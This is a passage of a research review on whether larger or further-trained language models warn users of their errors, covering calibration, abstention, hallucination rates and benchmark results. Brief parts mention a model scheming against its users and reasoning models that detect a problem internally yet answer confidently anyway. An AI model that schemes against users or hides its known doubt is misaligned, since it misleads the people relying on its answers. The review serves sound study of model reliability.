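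Size explains only part of this, because text-davinci-003 has the same 175 billion parameters as the largest original GPT-3 model but different post-training. To separate the effects of size and post-training, Zhou and colleagues plotted results against training compute, separately for base and post-trained models. Wrong answers did not fall with scale in either group. Among base models they rose considerably, even though correct answers also rose.

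Zhou and colleagues also calculated the hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, and found a large increase. Newly learned answers cannot fully explain this increase, because the overall error rate of the base models rose too. The larger models must have given wrong answers to some questions that the smaller models had avoided.

The larger models may not have lost any awareness of their limits. The avoidant category includes output that doesn't address the question, and most of the avoidance by base models was of this kind. A small model that responds to a sum by writing three more sums has not recognised that it can't add. A larger model that attempts the sum and gets it wrong makes a new error, but it may be no less aware of what it can't do. The new error is still worse for the user, who might believe a wrong total but would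 not mistake a list of sums for an answer. Among post-trained models, Zhou and colleagues found some shift from irrelevant text to admissions of ignorance, but it was inconsistent and did not make up for the overall fall in avoidance.

Errors were more frequent on hard questions, where a user might be on guard, but larger models still made them on easy questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct even at the lowest level of difficulty, after adjusting for guessing on the multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones. Science was an exception, as GPT-4 was almost perfect there up to medium difficulty. Models also rarely avoided hard questions much more than easy ones, so a user could not take an answer as a sign that the model could handle the question.

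In a second study, Zhou and colleagues asked people to mark the models' outputs as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or to say they were unsure. People often marked wrong answers as correct. This error was rare enough to be safe only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check by comparing letters. Participants could tell when a question was hard, but they did not reject more of the answers to harder questions. Most participants were not experts, so the result may not apply to someone like a pharmacist checking answers about drugs.

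Zhou and colleagues left out models that use outside tools or reason at length. They suspected that the trend had more to do with developers' pursuit of high benchmark scores and assistants that always looked helpful than with growth itself. Later evidence from OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini fits this explanation. It abstained on about half of the SimpleQA questions, far more often than GPT-4 did in these tests. The comparison is loose because the two tests used different questions, but it suggests that the decline in avoidance is reversible.

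### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Rewording a question can also change whether a model answers it correctly. Zhou and colleagues describe a user who gets a wrong answer to "Add 3913 and 92" and a right one to "3913 + 92 =". A user who asks again may notice such errors.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues measured this property in *The Hot Mess of AI*, which came out of a research fellowship programme at Anthropic. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times. For two multiple-choice tests, MMLU (general knowledge) and GPQA (graduate-level science), they used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and took three responses with each set. They then split the model's error into two parts:

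error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average response and the right answer. Variance measures how widely the individual responses scatter around that average.

The split is easiest to see with the Brier score, one of three scoring methods that Hägele and colleagues tried, with similar results. It represents each response as a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for every other option, then adds up the squared differences from the right answer. On a question with four options, imagine a model that picks the same wrong option all 30 times. Its bias² is 1² + 1² = 2, and its variance is 0. Another model picks the right option 40% of the time and each wrong option 20% of the time. For this model,

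bias² = 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48,

variance = 1 − (0.4² + 3 × 0.2²) = 0.72.

Its total error is 1.20, of which variance makes up 60%. Hägele and colleagues call this percentage *error-incoherence*.

In this example the variance is also the probability that two responses disagree. A user who asks the second model twice will get different answers 72% of the time, and then at least one of them must be wrong. Over 30 attempts, the right option will usually be the most common answer. Repeating a question can therefore reveal inconsistent errors, even if every answer sounds confident. It can't reveal the first model's consistent errors, because 30 identical wrong answers look just like 30 identical right ones.

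Hägele and colleagues checked this with 320 responses per GPQA question from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. When they averaged the responses in groups, bias didn't change, but variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, so averaging eight responses cuts it to an eighth. They point out that averaging is impractical for many agents, because the world doesn't reset between attempts. An agent that deletes the wrong database, for example, can't go back and try again.

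### How the split changes with size

Hägele and colleagues compared model sizes using Qwen3, a family of reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters. They sorted the MMLU questions into equal-sized groups by how long the 32B model reasoned about them. Accuracy fell as the reasoning got longer, so length served as a rough measure of difficulty.

Errors fell on both easy and hard questions as models got larger. The remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although Hägele and colleagues describe the trend on the hardest questions as noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate in every group of questions, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions than on easy ones.

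In an invented example, making a model larger cuts bias², the consistent part of its error, from 0.6 to 0.2 on hard questions and cuts variance from 0.4 to 0.3. Total error halves, and variance rises from 40% to 60% of the total. On easy questions, bias² falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and variance from 0.3 to 0.05. Total error falls by 70%, and bias² rises from 40% to two thirds of the total, even though it has halved in absolute terms.

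Relying on repeated sampling is more worrying for easy questions. A large model makes few errors on them, but resampling will expose a smaller share of those errors, and people are probably less inclined to check answers to questions that look easy. If the trend on the hardest questions is real, resampling would become more useful for them as models grow.

Evidence from other model families is mixed. On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence also tended to increase with model size in Google's Gemma3 family but not in Meta's Llama3. On the hardest GPQA questions, it tended to increase with size in all three families.

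Hägele and colleagues also trained small models, from 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that the models learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. However, variance in this experiment measures differences between runs from different starting points, not between repeated runs from the same one. The models always chose their most probable next step, so repeating a run from the same starting point would have given an identical result.

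### The dispute over the size result

The paper's abstract says that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this selective, because coherence stayed the same or increased with size in most of the experiments on size. For example, in the Gemma3 results on MMLU, error-incoherence fell as the models got larger on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. The post says the increases in incoherence for Qwen3 are probably noise.

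Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's co-authors, replied that the overall result depends on how one weighs the experiments, since two of the three settings show a robust positive relationship. One of those two used small imitation models. The other was a survey in which one group of people ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence and another ranked them by coherence. Only 11 people did the ranking, and they gave opinions about behaviour in general. In the third setting, actual language models of different sizes answered questions, and Sohl-Dickstein agrees that the results were mixed. This setting should count for much more than the other two in judging how a language model's mistakes change as it grows.

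The critics also object to the word "incoherence". The LessWrong post gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of its error is variance, so it scores as highly incoherent, yet it is hardly ever wrong. Another co-author conceded in the discussion that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The revised summary of *The Hot Mess of AI* on Anthropic's blog describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent" but still concludes that scale alone won't eliminate incoherent errors.

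According to the same summary, the most robust result is that errors vary more when models reason for longer or take more actions. This held for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3. Harder questions need more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had similar accuracy but more variable errors. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests instead that a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the answer options than a short one. If so, the pattern might come from the questions and reveal little about the models. That seems a fair objection to the claim that longer reasoning makes errors more variable, but a user who sees a long, winding answer still has a reason to ask again.

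For unknowing errors, the more serious limitation is that a model may be aware of its consistent errors. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the variable errors alone combine several problems with different causes and remedies. The consistent errors are just as varied. Sohl-Dickstein says that a system scheming against its users would show up as bias, because it would reliably produce an outcome they did not want, and such a system would know what it was doing. Even an admission of ignorance can count as bias. In the main results, the models from Anthropic and OpenAI gave a probability for each answer option. A model that gave all four options 25% every time would have no variance, so its error would be entirely consistent, even though it had told the user as clearly as it could that it did not know the answer.

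### False claims later in a long answer

When a model writes several paragraphs rather than a single quiz answer, an early mistake becomes part of the text from which it predicts the rest, and the model may build on it. Chakrabarti argues that this effect is stronger in larger models. The paper is a single-author preprint, and it breaks error into components only for models with 1.7B to 14B parameters, so its bold title warrants some caution.

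Chakrabarti had 11 models from the Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama-3 families write long answers without access to sources. Anthropic's Claude then split each answer into separate claims and marked which ones the evidence supported, using web search in most cases. From these labels, Chakrabarti estimated how often claims were unsupported at the start of an answer and how much that rate rose by the end. The "relative rise" is the increase divided by the starting rate, so a model that goes from 10% unsupported claims to 25% has a relative rise of 150%.

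The table gives the Qwen3 results on LongFact++, a set of open-ended factual prompts. The first three columns of figures are Chakrabarti's. The last column gives the approximate increase in percentage points, which is the starting rate multiplied by the relative rise.

| Model | Supported claims overall | Unsupported at the start | Relative rise | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 37.1% | 63.0% | 13.9% | 9 |
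| 1.7B | 51.7% | 38.3% | 48.5% | 19 |
| 4B | 59.3% | 26.5% | 86.6% | 23 |
| 8B | 65.0% | 21.2% | 96.6% | 20 |
| 14B | 68.7% | 18.7% | 82.1% | 15 |
| 32B | 75.2% | 11.1% | 152.8% | 17 |

The relative rise in unsupported claims grows about elevenfold from the smallest model to the largest, but the rise in percentage points peaks at the 4B model and is smaller in the three larger models. By the end of an answer, roughly 28% of the 32B model's claims are unsupported, compared with 72% for the 0.6B model. A reader would be better off with the larger model at every point in the text. The paper's most dramatic figure, a 39-fold growth in degradation, comes from a set of biographies and has the same weakness, since the larger model starts from a much lower rate. The figure is also imprecise, because the estimate for the 32B model is 230%, give or take 79.

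Chakrabarti anticipates part of this objection. The statistical model behind the relative rises also estimates a slope, without dividing by the starting rate. The slope shows a significant decline within answers in 20 of 22 combinations of model and test on the biographies and LongFact++. But on LongFact++ the slope is about as steep for the 4B model as for the 8B, and only a little steeper for the 32B. The evidence that answers get worse as they go on is therefore considerably better than the evidence that they get worse faster in larger models.

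Chakrabarti also looked at what follows an unsupported claim. In answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, the 0.6B model made an unsupported claim 74% of the time after a supported one and 80% of the time after an unsupported one. For the 8B model, the figures were 29% and 50%. Both rates were lower in the larger model, but the ratio between them rose from 1.08 to 1.71. In this sense, mistakes "snowball" faster in larger models. An unsupported claim from the 8B model is a stronger sign that the next claim will be unsupported too. Some of that may reflect subject matter, since the obscure facts in an answer may come in clusters.

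### Doubt that fades after the first mistake

The part of the paper that bears most on awareness compares a model's own uncertainty with its disagreement with a larger model, which Chakrabarti calls the *oracle*. For each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), the disagreement is

δ = log p(model) − log p(oracle).

If the model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the oracle gives it 0.1, then δ is ln 5, or about 1.6. Averaging the square of δ over the tokens the model might choose gives

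average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ.

Chakrabarti calls the first part *bias* and the second *risk*. They differ from the quantities in *The Hot Mess of AI* because the variance here is across candidate tokens at one point in one answer, and the reference is another model's output rather than the correct answer. Both parts shrank as Qwen3 models grew from 1.7B to 14B, but bias shrank faster, so the share of risk rose from 31% to 49%. The oracle was the 32B model of the same family, so a factual error shared by both models would not show up.

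The model's uncertainty about its next token and its disagreement with the oracle both jumped at the first unsupported claim in an answer. The increase in uncertainty halved in less than one token, while the increase in disagreement took roughly three to five tokens to halve. Chakrabarti found the same general pattern when the oracle was DeepSeek-V3, a model from another developer.

*Semantic entropy* is used to detect a model's doubt by measuring how much the meaning varies across repeated samples. In Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 8B, it was about 30% lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on the first one in the run. There were nearly four times as many follow-on claims as first ones, so the signal was weaker for most of the unsupported claims.

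The gap between first and later mistakes was about the same at every size, at 0.10 for the 0.6B model and 0.09 for the 8B. The signal got weaker with size, falling from 0.37 to 0.26 on first mistakes and from 0.26 to 0.17 on later ones. This could mean that larger models give less warning of their errors, or only that they vary less on all claims, including true ones. In the second case, a user could lower the alarm threshold and detect errors just as well. Telling these explanations apart requires scores for supported claims or an AUROC for each size, but the published comparison covers only unsupported claims.

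Chakrabarti tested the causal explanation by intervening as the models wrote. Whenever disagreement with the oracle passed a threshold, the program reduced the risk and held the bias fixed. Unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74% across six models. This is decent evidence that choices made during writing contribute to later errors, in addition to gaps in the model's knowledge. Chakrabarti says the result is only an upper limit on what a remedy could achieve, because the method needs a stronger model running alongside. The experiments also leave out reasoning before the answer, which might let a model catch the first mistake before writing it down. Nearly all of the results depend on Claude's labels, which no human checked.

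### What a comparison of sizes can test

These experiments are well suited to testing whether errors become rarer as models grow, because every model gets the same questions. Errors mostly do become rarer, and the main exception is Zhou and colleagues' avoidant models.

These experiments can only partly test whether the remaining errors come with a warning signal, because each study uses a different signal. Kadavath and colleagues studied confidence, Zhou and colleagues counted non-answers, Hägele and colleagues measured disagreement between attempts, and Chakrabarti tracked uncertainty from token to token. A model could improve on one of these as it grows and get worse on another. A better test would record all four signals on the same questions for one model family and report how well they separate right answers from wrong ones at each size.

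These experiments mostly can't measure total harm, because a fixed set of questions doesn't show how much work people give a model or how much harm each error does. Zhou and colleagues did measure another quantity needed to estimate total harm, the share of errors that people miss, but their participants were marking answers in a survey and had nothing at stake if they were wrong.

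## Experiments that vary how a model is trained

Developers can make a model more capable by training it further, without making it larger. Researchers can then compare the same model before and after a training step, which removes many of the differences that complicate comparisons between models of different sizes. If a model's ability to tell when it is wrong improved with its capability, its confidence should track its errors at least as well after the step as before.

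### GPT-4 before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison of this kind, though the model is now several generations old. It plots calibration on multiple-choice questions for the base model and for the same model after post-training. Each plot groups answers by the probability the model gave them and shows what share of each group was right, so perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. The base model's results were close to the diagonal, but the post-trained model's were further from it, and according to the caption, post-training hurt calibration significantly. Post-training hardly changed average accuracy on multiple-choice exams.

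The second plot may mean that the model no longer represents its uncertainty, or only that these probabilities no longer reflect it. Suppose a model estimates that "yes" has a 70% chance of being right and "no" has 30%. If training rewards right answers, the model does best by always saying "yes", which is right 70% of the time. Saying "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time would be right in only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases. Training therefore pushes the probability of the word "yes" towards 100%, even if the model's underlying estimate is still 70%.

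Some of the damage can be repaired without retraining. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) describes a method that uses a small base model to correct the confidence of a post-trained one. Using Google's Gemma-3-12B as the base model reduced the *calibration error* (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 21% to 7%.

A comparison between two generations of models was more encouraging. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 answered questions from the US medical licensing exam. Among answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96, 93% were right. Among GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability, 55% were right. But the models differed in more than their post-training, so the result doesn't show which change helped.

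### Confidence measured over meanings

The probability of a single word is a poor measure of a model's confidence in an open-ended answer, because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Paris" and "It's Paris". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped those that gave the same answer, using another language model where simple text matching would not work. If 35 of the 50 responses give the answer "Paris", the model's *semantic confidence* is 70%. The model is semantically calibrated if its semantic confidence matches how often its most common answer is right, for example 70% of the time on questions where its confidence is 70%.

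No developer trains base models to be calibrated over the meanings of their answers, but Nakkiran and colleagues argue that this calibration follows from minimising log loss. If the answers a model gives with 70% confidence are right only 60% of the time, making every phrasing of those answers less likely could lower its loss. They prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no such adjustment can lower its loss.

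A model writes one word at a time, so it can make the adjustment only if it can internally estimate, before writing anything, how likely it is to end up saying "Paris". That is plausible for a question about a capital city but much less so for a long calculation. Nakkiran and colleagues also assume that training finds every adjustment that is easy to learn, which they have only partly proved. They therefore tested the theory's predictions in more than 650 experiments, using models with roughly 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, two sets of trivia or factual questions and two sets of maths problems.

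Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with under a billion parameters. Accuracy had no visible relationship with calibration error. Kadavath and colleagues had found that larger models were better calibrated, but they used multiple-choice questions, and the two results can both be true. For base models answering open questions, greater capability seems neither to help calibration nor to harm it. (The experiments do not measure discrimination, so a more capable base model might still separate its right answers from its wrong ones better.)

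Post-trained models were often overconfident. The clearest comparison tested one base model, Mistral-7B, after each of two further training stages. The model remained fairly well calibrated after *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to predict example responses, still by minimising log loss. It became significantly miscalibrated after *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which no longer minimises that log loss and instead uses pairs of responses to teach a model to favour the one that people or another model preferred. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found that, among the methods it compared, calibration was worst after DPO and best after a form of fine-tuning designed to restore it.

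Written reasoning also disrupted calibration on maths, but it made base models underconfident. For example, if 30 of 50 attempts reach the right total and the other 20 scatter over different wrong ones, the most common answer is right but the confidence is only 60%. This mismatch causes false alarms rather than unflagged errors. The pattern was more worrying in post-trained models that reasoned in writing, which were underconfident on grade-school problems and overconfident on harder, mostly competition-level ones.

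Studies disagree about whether post-training does harm. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports lower calibration error and higher AUROC in post-trained Qwen3 models than in their base versions, at every size tested and with three ways of estimating uncertainty. One possible reason for the disagreement is that base models have had little training in following instructions, including instructions to state their confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues asked the base version of Qwen2.5-7B to state its confidence in its answers. On questions that required combining information from several paragraphs, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than chance. Nakkiran and colleagues, however, found that base models from the same Qwen2.5 series were well calibrated when confidence was measured by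 how often their sampled answers agreed. The two studies used different questions, so this is not a strict comparison, but a model can evidently contain usable information about its own reliability and still report it poorly.

### Questions that have no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) draws on 20 datasets for more than 35,000 questions to which a model should respond by saying why it can't give a definite answer. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or concern events after the model's training. Others leave it unclear what the user wants or omit necessary background information, such as the dog's weight in "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?"

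Kirichenko and colleagues counted a response as an abstention if it declined to answer, expressed uncertainty or pointed out the problem with the question. Their main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Another language model classified the responses, and it was right on 88% of a sample that people had checked. Scores ranged from almost perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on a medical dataset.

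Increasing the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on average abstention. But more accurate models abstained more on maths problems with missing information and less on questions whose answers had changed since training.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning training by comparing two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They were worse at abstaining even on maths and science questions, where their accuracy had improved, and they often invented information missing from the questions. Letting one of them, s1.1, reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed flat or fell. Longer reasoning gave mixed results for OpenAI's o1.

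Tülu 3's developers released a copy of the models after each stage of post-training, so the effects of each stage can be compared. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO increased abstention on most kinds of question. The exception was questions with missing background information, where abstention dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning, perhaps because the training examples rarely included such questions. The last stage, reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can verify, then reduced abstention. DPO damaged calibration in the Mistral experiment but made models more willing to decline here, which suggests that the same training step can improve one kind of warning and worsen another.

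*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites the 24% figure but notes that two pairs of models are a weak basis for a general claim about reasoning. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) later compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, with up to 32 billion parameters, in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. To give the reasoning models a fair chance, they told them that information might be missing and that they should abstain if it was. The gap between answering well and abstaining well was still considerably larger in the reasoning versions. The ordinary versions abstained correctly more often than they answered correctly, though four of the six pairs accounted for that result.

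Tsvilodub and colleagues also gave a sample of the questions to people and analysed responses from 83 participants. They recognised unanswerable questions more reliably than any of the reasoning models did, and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones. The models tended to write at least as much for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones. They usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, but continued reasoning anyway.

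That detail matters for whether models are unaware of these errors. Kirichenko and colleagues also found more expressions of doubt in the models' reasoning than in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models can internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. In these cases the model detected the problem, but the user's only warning, if any, was in a long reasoning trace that few people would read.

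### Why studies of reasoning disagree

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, by Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), seems to contradict these findings. They asked six reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts to answer questions and rate their confidence on a ten-level scale from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning models did better on every measure of confidence.

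On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was right less often than its ordinary counterpart (57% versus 64%), but its confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones (AUROC of 0.72 versus 0.64), so greater accuracy does not explain the gain. Yoon and colleagues attribute the improvement to considering alternatives and going back over earlier steps. A model's confidence became more accurate as its reasoning progressed, and less accurate when those habits were removed from the reasoning. Ordinary models also improved when given examples of this slower style.

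*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) reports a result in the other direction. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted how confident scientific experts were in statements drawn mostly from reports on climate change and causes of cancer. It overestimated the experts' confidence in the climate statements by 6 percentage points without reasoning, and by 21 points with a budget of 384 tokens for reasoning.

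These studies ask the models for quite different things.

| Study | Task | How the study obtains the warning | Effect of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Questions with known answers | Model states its confidence on request | Better |
| Nakkiran and colleagues | Maths problems | Agreement among 50 responses | Worse calibration, often from too little confidence |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Unanswerable questions mixed with answerable ones | Model has to raise the problem unprompted | Worse |
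| *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* | Predicting experts' confidence | Model's prediction | Worse |

The results are compatible if reasoning helps a model judge an answer when asked, but training for right answers makes it less likely to say, without being asked, that a question has no right answer. The climate test is the least relevant, because misjudging how sure other people are is different from misjudging oneself. The findings of Yoon and colleagues are encouraging for a user who can ask for a confidence score. They apply less to the person with the dog, who doesn't know that anything is missing and so has no reason to ask.

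### Paying models for accurate confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning on checkable questions pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which, as Kalai and colleagues argue of training and grading in general, rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty. Damani and colleagues changed the payment. Their model gives an answer together with a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

reward = c − (q − c)²,

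where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer at full confidence earns 1, and a wrong answer at full confidence earns −1. A wrong answer at 10% confidence costs only 0.01.

Suppose the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right. Its average reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 if it claims certainty and 0.36 if it states 60% confidence. In general, a model whose answer has probability p of being right gets the highest average reward, p², by stating p as its confidence. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

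If the penalty were log loss instead of the squared difference, the model could earn more by answering wrongly on purpose. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. Damani and colleagues avoid this because the squared penalty never exceeds 1.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B with each reward on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they had removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs. They then tested both models on new questions of this kind and on six other datasets covering trivia, science, common sense and maths. All the confidence figures below come from the text the models produced.

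| | Base model | Plain reward | Reward for accurate confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained task:** accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| **Six other tests:** accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The plain reward raised accuracy by 23 percentage points on the trained task and cut calibration error from 0.53 to 0.37. Calibration error fell only because accuracy rose, so the drop does not show that the model became more aware of its errors. A model that claimed to be 100% sure of every answer and was right 63% of the time would also have a calibration error of exactly 0.37. The trained model's AUROC was 0.50, which means its stated confidence contained no information about which answers were wrong.

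With the new reward, accuracy was less than a percentage point lower, and the stated confidence became fairly informative. The two trained models have the same size, the same starting point and nearly the same accuracy, so capability can't explain why only one gives useful warnings. Reducing an error through targeted training doesn't show that greater capability would reduce it by default.

The probabilities the plain-reward model gave to the words of its answers still partly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.72 on the trained task, slightly higher than for the stated confidence of the model trained for calibration. The AUROC fell to 0.60 on the six other tests, and after similar training on maths problems it was close to chance even on maths. Asking the plain-reward model to reason about its uncertainty before stating its confidence only reduced its calibration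 error from 0.37 to 0.34.

Gains from the new reward carried over only partly to unfamiliar tests. The calibration error there was 0.21, about half that of the base model but still large enough to mislead a user. The model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true. In the maths experiment, the new reward barely reduced accuracy on maths compared with the plain reward, but reduced it by 1.6 percentage points on five unfamiliar tests. Damani and colleagues also showed the model 500 worked analyses of uncertainty before the reinforcement learning. This gave the best calibration on the unfamiliar tests, but accuracy there fell to 43.8%, compared with 52.5% with the plain reward.

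### Later methods, and who has to apply them

In a later paper, *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) rewarded a model with 3 billion parameters for answering answerable questions correctly, and for declining unanswerable ones and correctly identifying what was missing. On unanswerable questions, the model became competitive with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. Liang and colleagues take this to suggest that models can learn such behaviour from rewards and need not rely on scale alone.

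Tsvilodub and colleagues applied their finding about wasted reasoning by designing a reward that penalises a model for continuing to reason after it has established whether crucial information is missing. In several models with 4 or 8 billion parameters, abstention improved by 14.7% on average and reasoning became 44% shorter, while the models kept their ability to answer ordinary questions. The training and test questions did not overlap but came from the same benchmarks, so these gains are weaker evidence of improvement on unfamiliar tasks than those of Damani and colleagues.

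The distinction between capability and targeted training may have little practical importance. If the fix is easy and users want it, developers will apply it, and newer models will give better warnings whatever the cause. There is some sign of this. Scale, a company that evaluates AI models, tested two OpenAI models on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. o1's stated confidence averaged 93%, but only 8% of its answers were right. For the later o3, the figures were 55% and 20%. o3 was still badly overconfident, but its confidence was lower than o1's even though its accuracy was higher, and there is no reason to expect that from the plain reward.

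This reply changes what a safety plan can assume, however. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes to the many people who already work on making AI more capable. Those people will fix a model's failure to warn that it may be wrong only if they also decide to reward accurate confidence, and a team that trains only for right answers could raise every accuracy score without doing so. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* argues that the loss of abstention depends on the training set-up rather than on reasoning itself. It says this account would be refuted if a single change, with no reward for abstaining or answering selectively, fixed the loss of abstention along with two other reliability problems of reasoning models.

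The reward used by Damani and colleagues also requires knowing whether each answer was right, so developers can apply it to trivia and maths but not to a safety assessment that nobody knows how to grade. For such assessments, they would have to rely on good calibration carrying over from questions they can check. It carried over only partly even between ordinary question-answering tests.

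## Factual-question tests across successive frontier models

Developers usually change several things at once when they release a new model, so scores from successive releases can't isolate the effect of size or of a training method. But the scores show the combined effect of ordinary progress. A safety plan relies on that progress if it leaves reducing mistakes to the people already making AI more capable.

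### Short questions in 2024 and 2025

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 short questions, each with one answer that should not change over time. According to *SimpleQA*, an unsigned summary of the benchmark, two trainers had to give the same answer to each question independently, and about 3% of the questions are faulty. A language model grades every response as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

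Accuracy has mostly risen. *SimpleQA Failure Analysis*, which collects published scores, lists 38% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 49% for o3, 55% for GPT-5 with reasoning, and 54% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.5, a large model released before o3 and without reasoning training, got 62.5%, so models that reason better don't necessarily know more facts.

In OpenAI's GPT-5 release, the more capable model gave more wrong answers as well as more right ones. According to the system card (the developer's report on a model's tests and risks), the reasoning version of GPT-5 answered 55% of questions correctly and 40% wrongly, and did not attempt the other 5%. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, was therefore 40 ÷ 45, or 89%. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, which gives a hallucination rate of 33%.

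PersonQA, an internal OpenAI test, asks for publicly available facts about people. It became well known in April 2025, when OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini reported that both hallucinated more on it than the older o1. The card's "hallucination rate" seems to be the share of all questions answered wrongly, which this report calls the error rate. The last two columns below are calculated from the first two.

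| PersonQA | Right | Wrong (error rate) | Neither | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 30% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 75% |

OpenAI expected o4-mini to do badly because smaller models know less about the world. It explained o3's result by saying that the model makes more claims overall, and so more accurate and more inaccurate ones. It added that the cause needed more research.

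The explanation fits the figures but mostly restates them. o3's share of right answers was 12 percentage points higher than o1's, and its share of wrong answers was 17 points higher. Newly learned answers alone can't explain why the error rate doubled, because on at least 17% of the questions o3 gave a false answer where o1 had declined or answered correctly.

Few PersonQA results are available for later models. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, got about 30% right and 49% wrong. The Day After AI's *ChatGPT 5.1 vs Rivals* notes the lack of published PersonQA results in its summary of GPT-5's scores. It is therefore unclear whether later OpenAI models reversed the rise on this test, though a newer benchmark has tracked the same behaviour in much more detail.

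### A test that charges for wrong answers

Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, introduced 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed ambiguous ones. A typical question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The model has no search or other tools, and it is told that abstaining is better than being wrong, so it should answer only if it is confident.

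Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score is

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions.

A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, which is the penalty Kalai and colleagues propose for a confidence threshold of 50%. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the first 36 models.

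Jackson and colleagues use nearly the same formula for the hallucination rate as the one used so far, but they count partially correct answers alongside abstentions. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% correctly and ranked first because it declined to answer more often. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported in its launch announcement that Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates.

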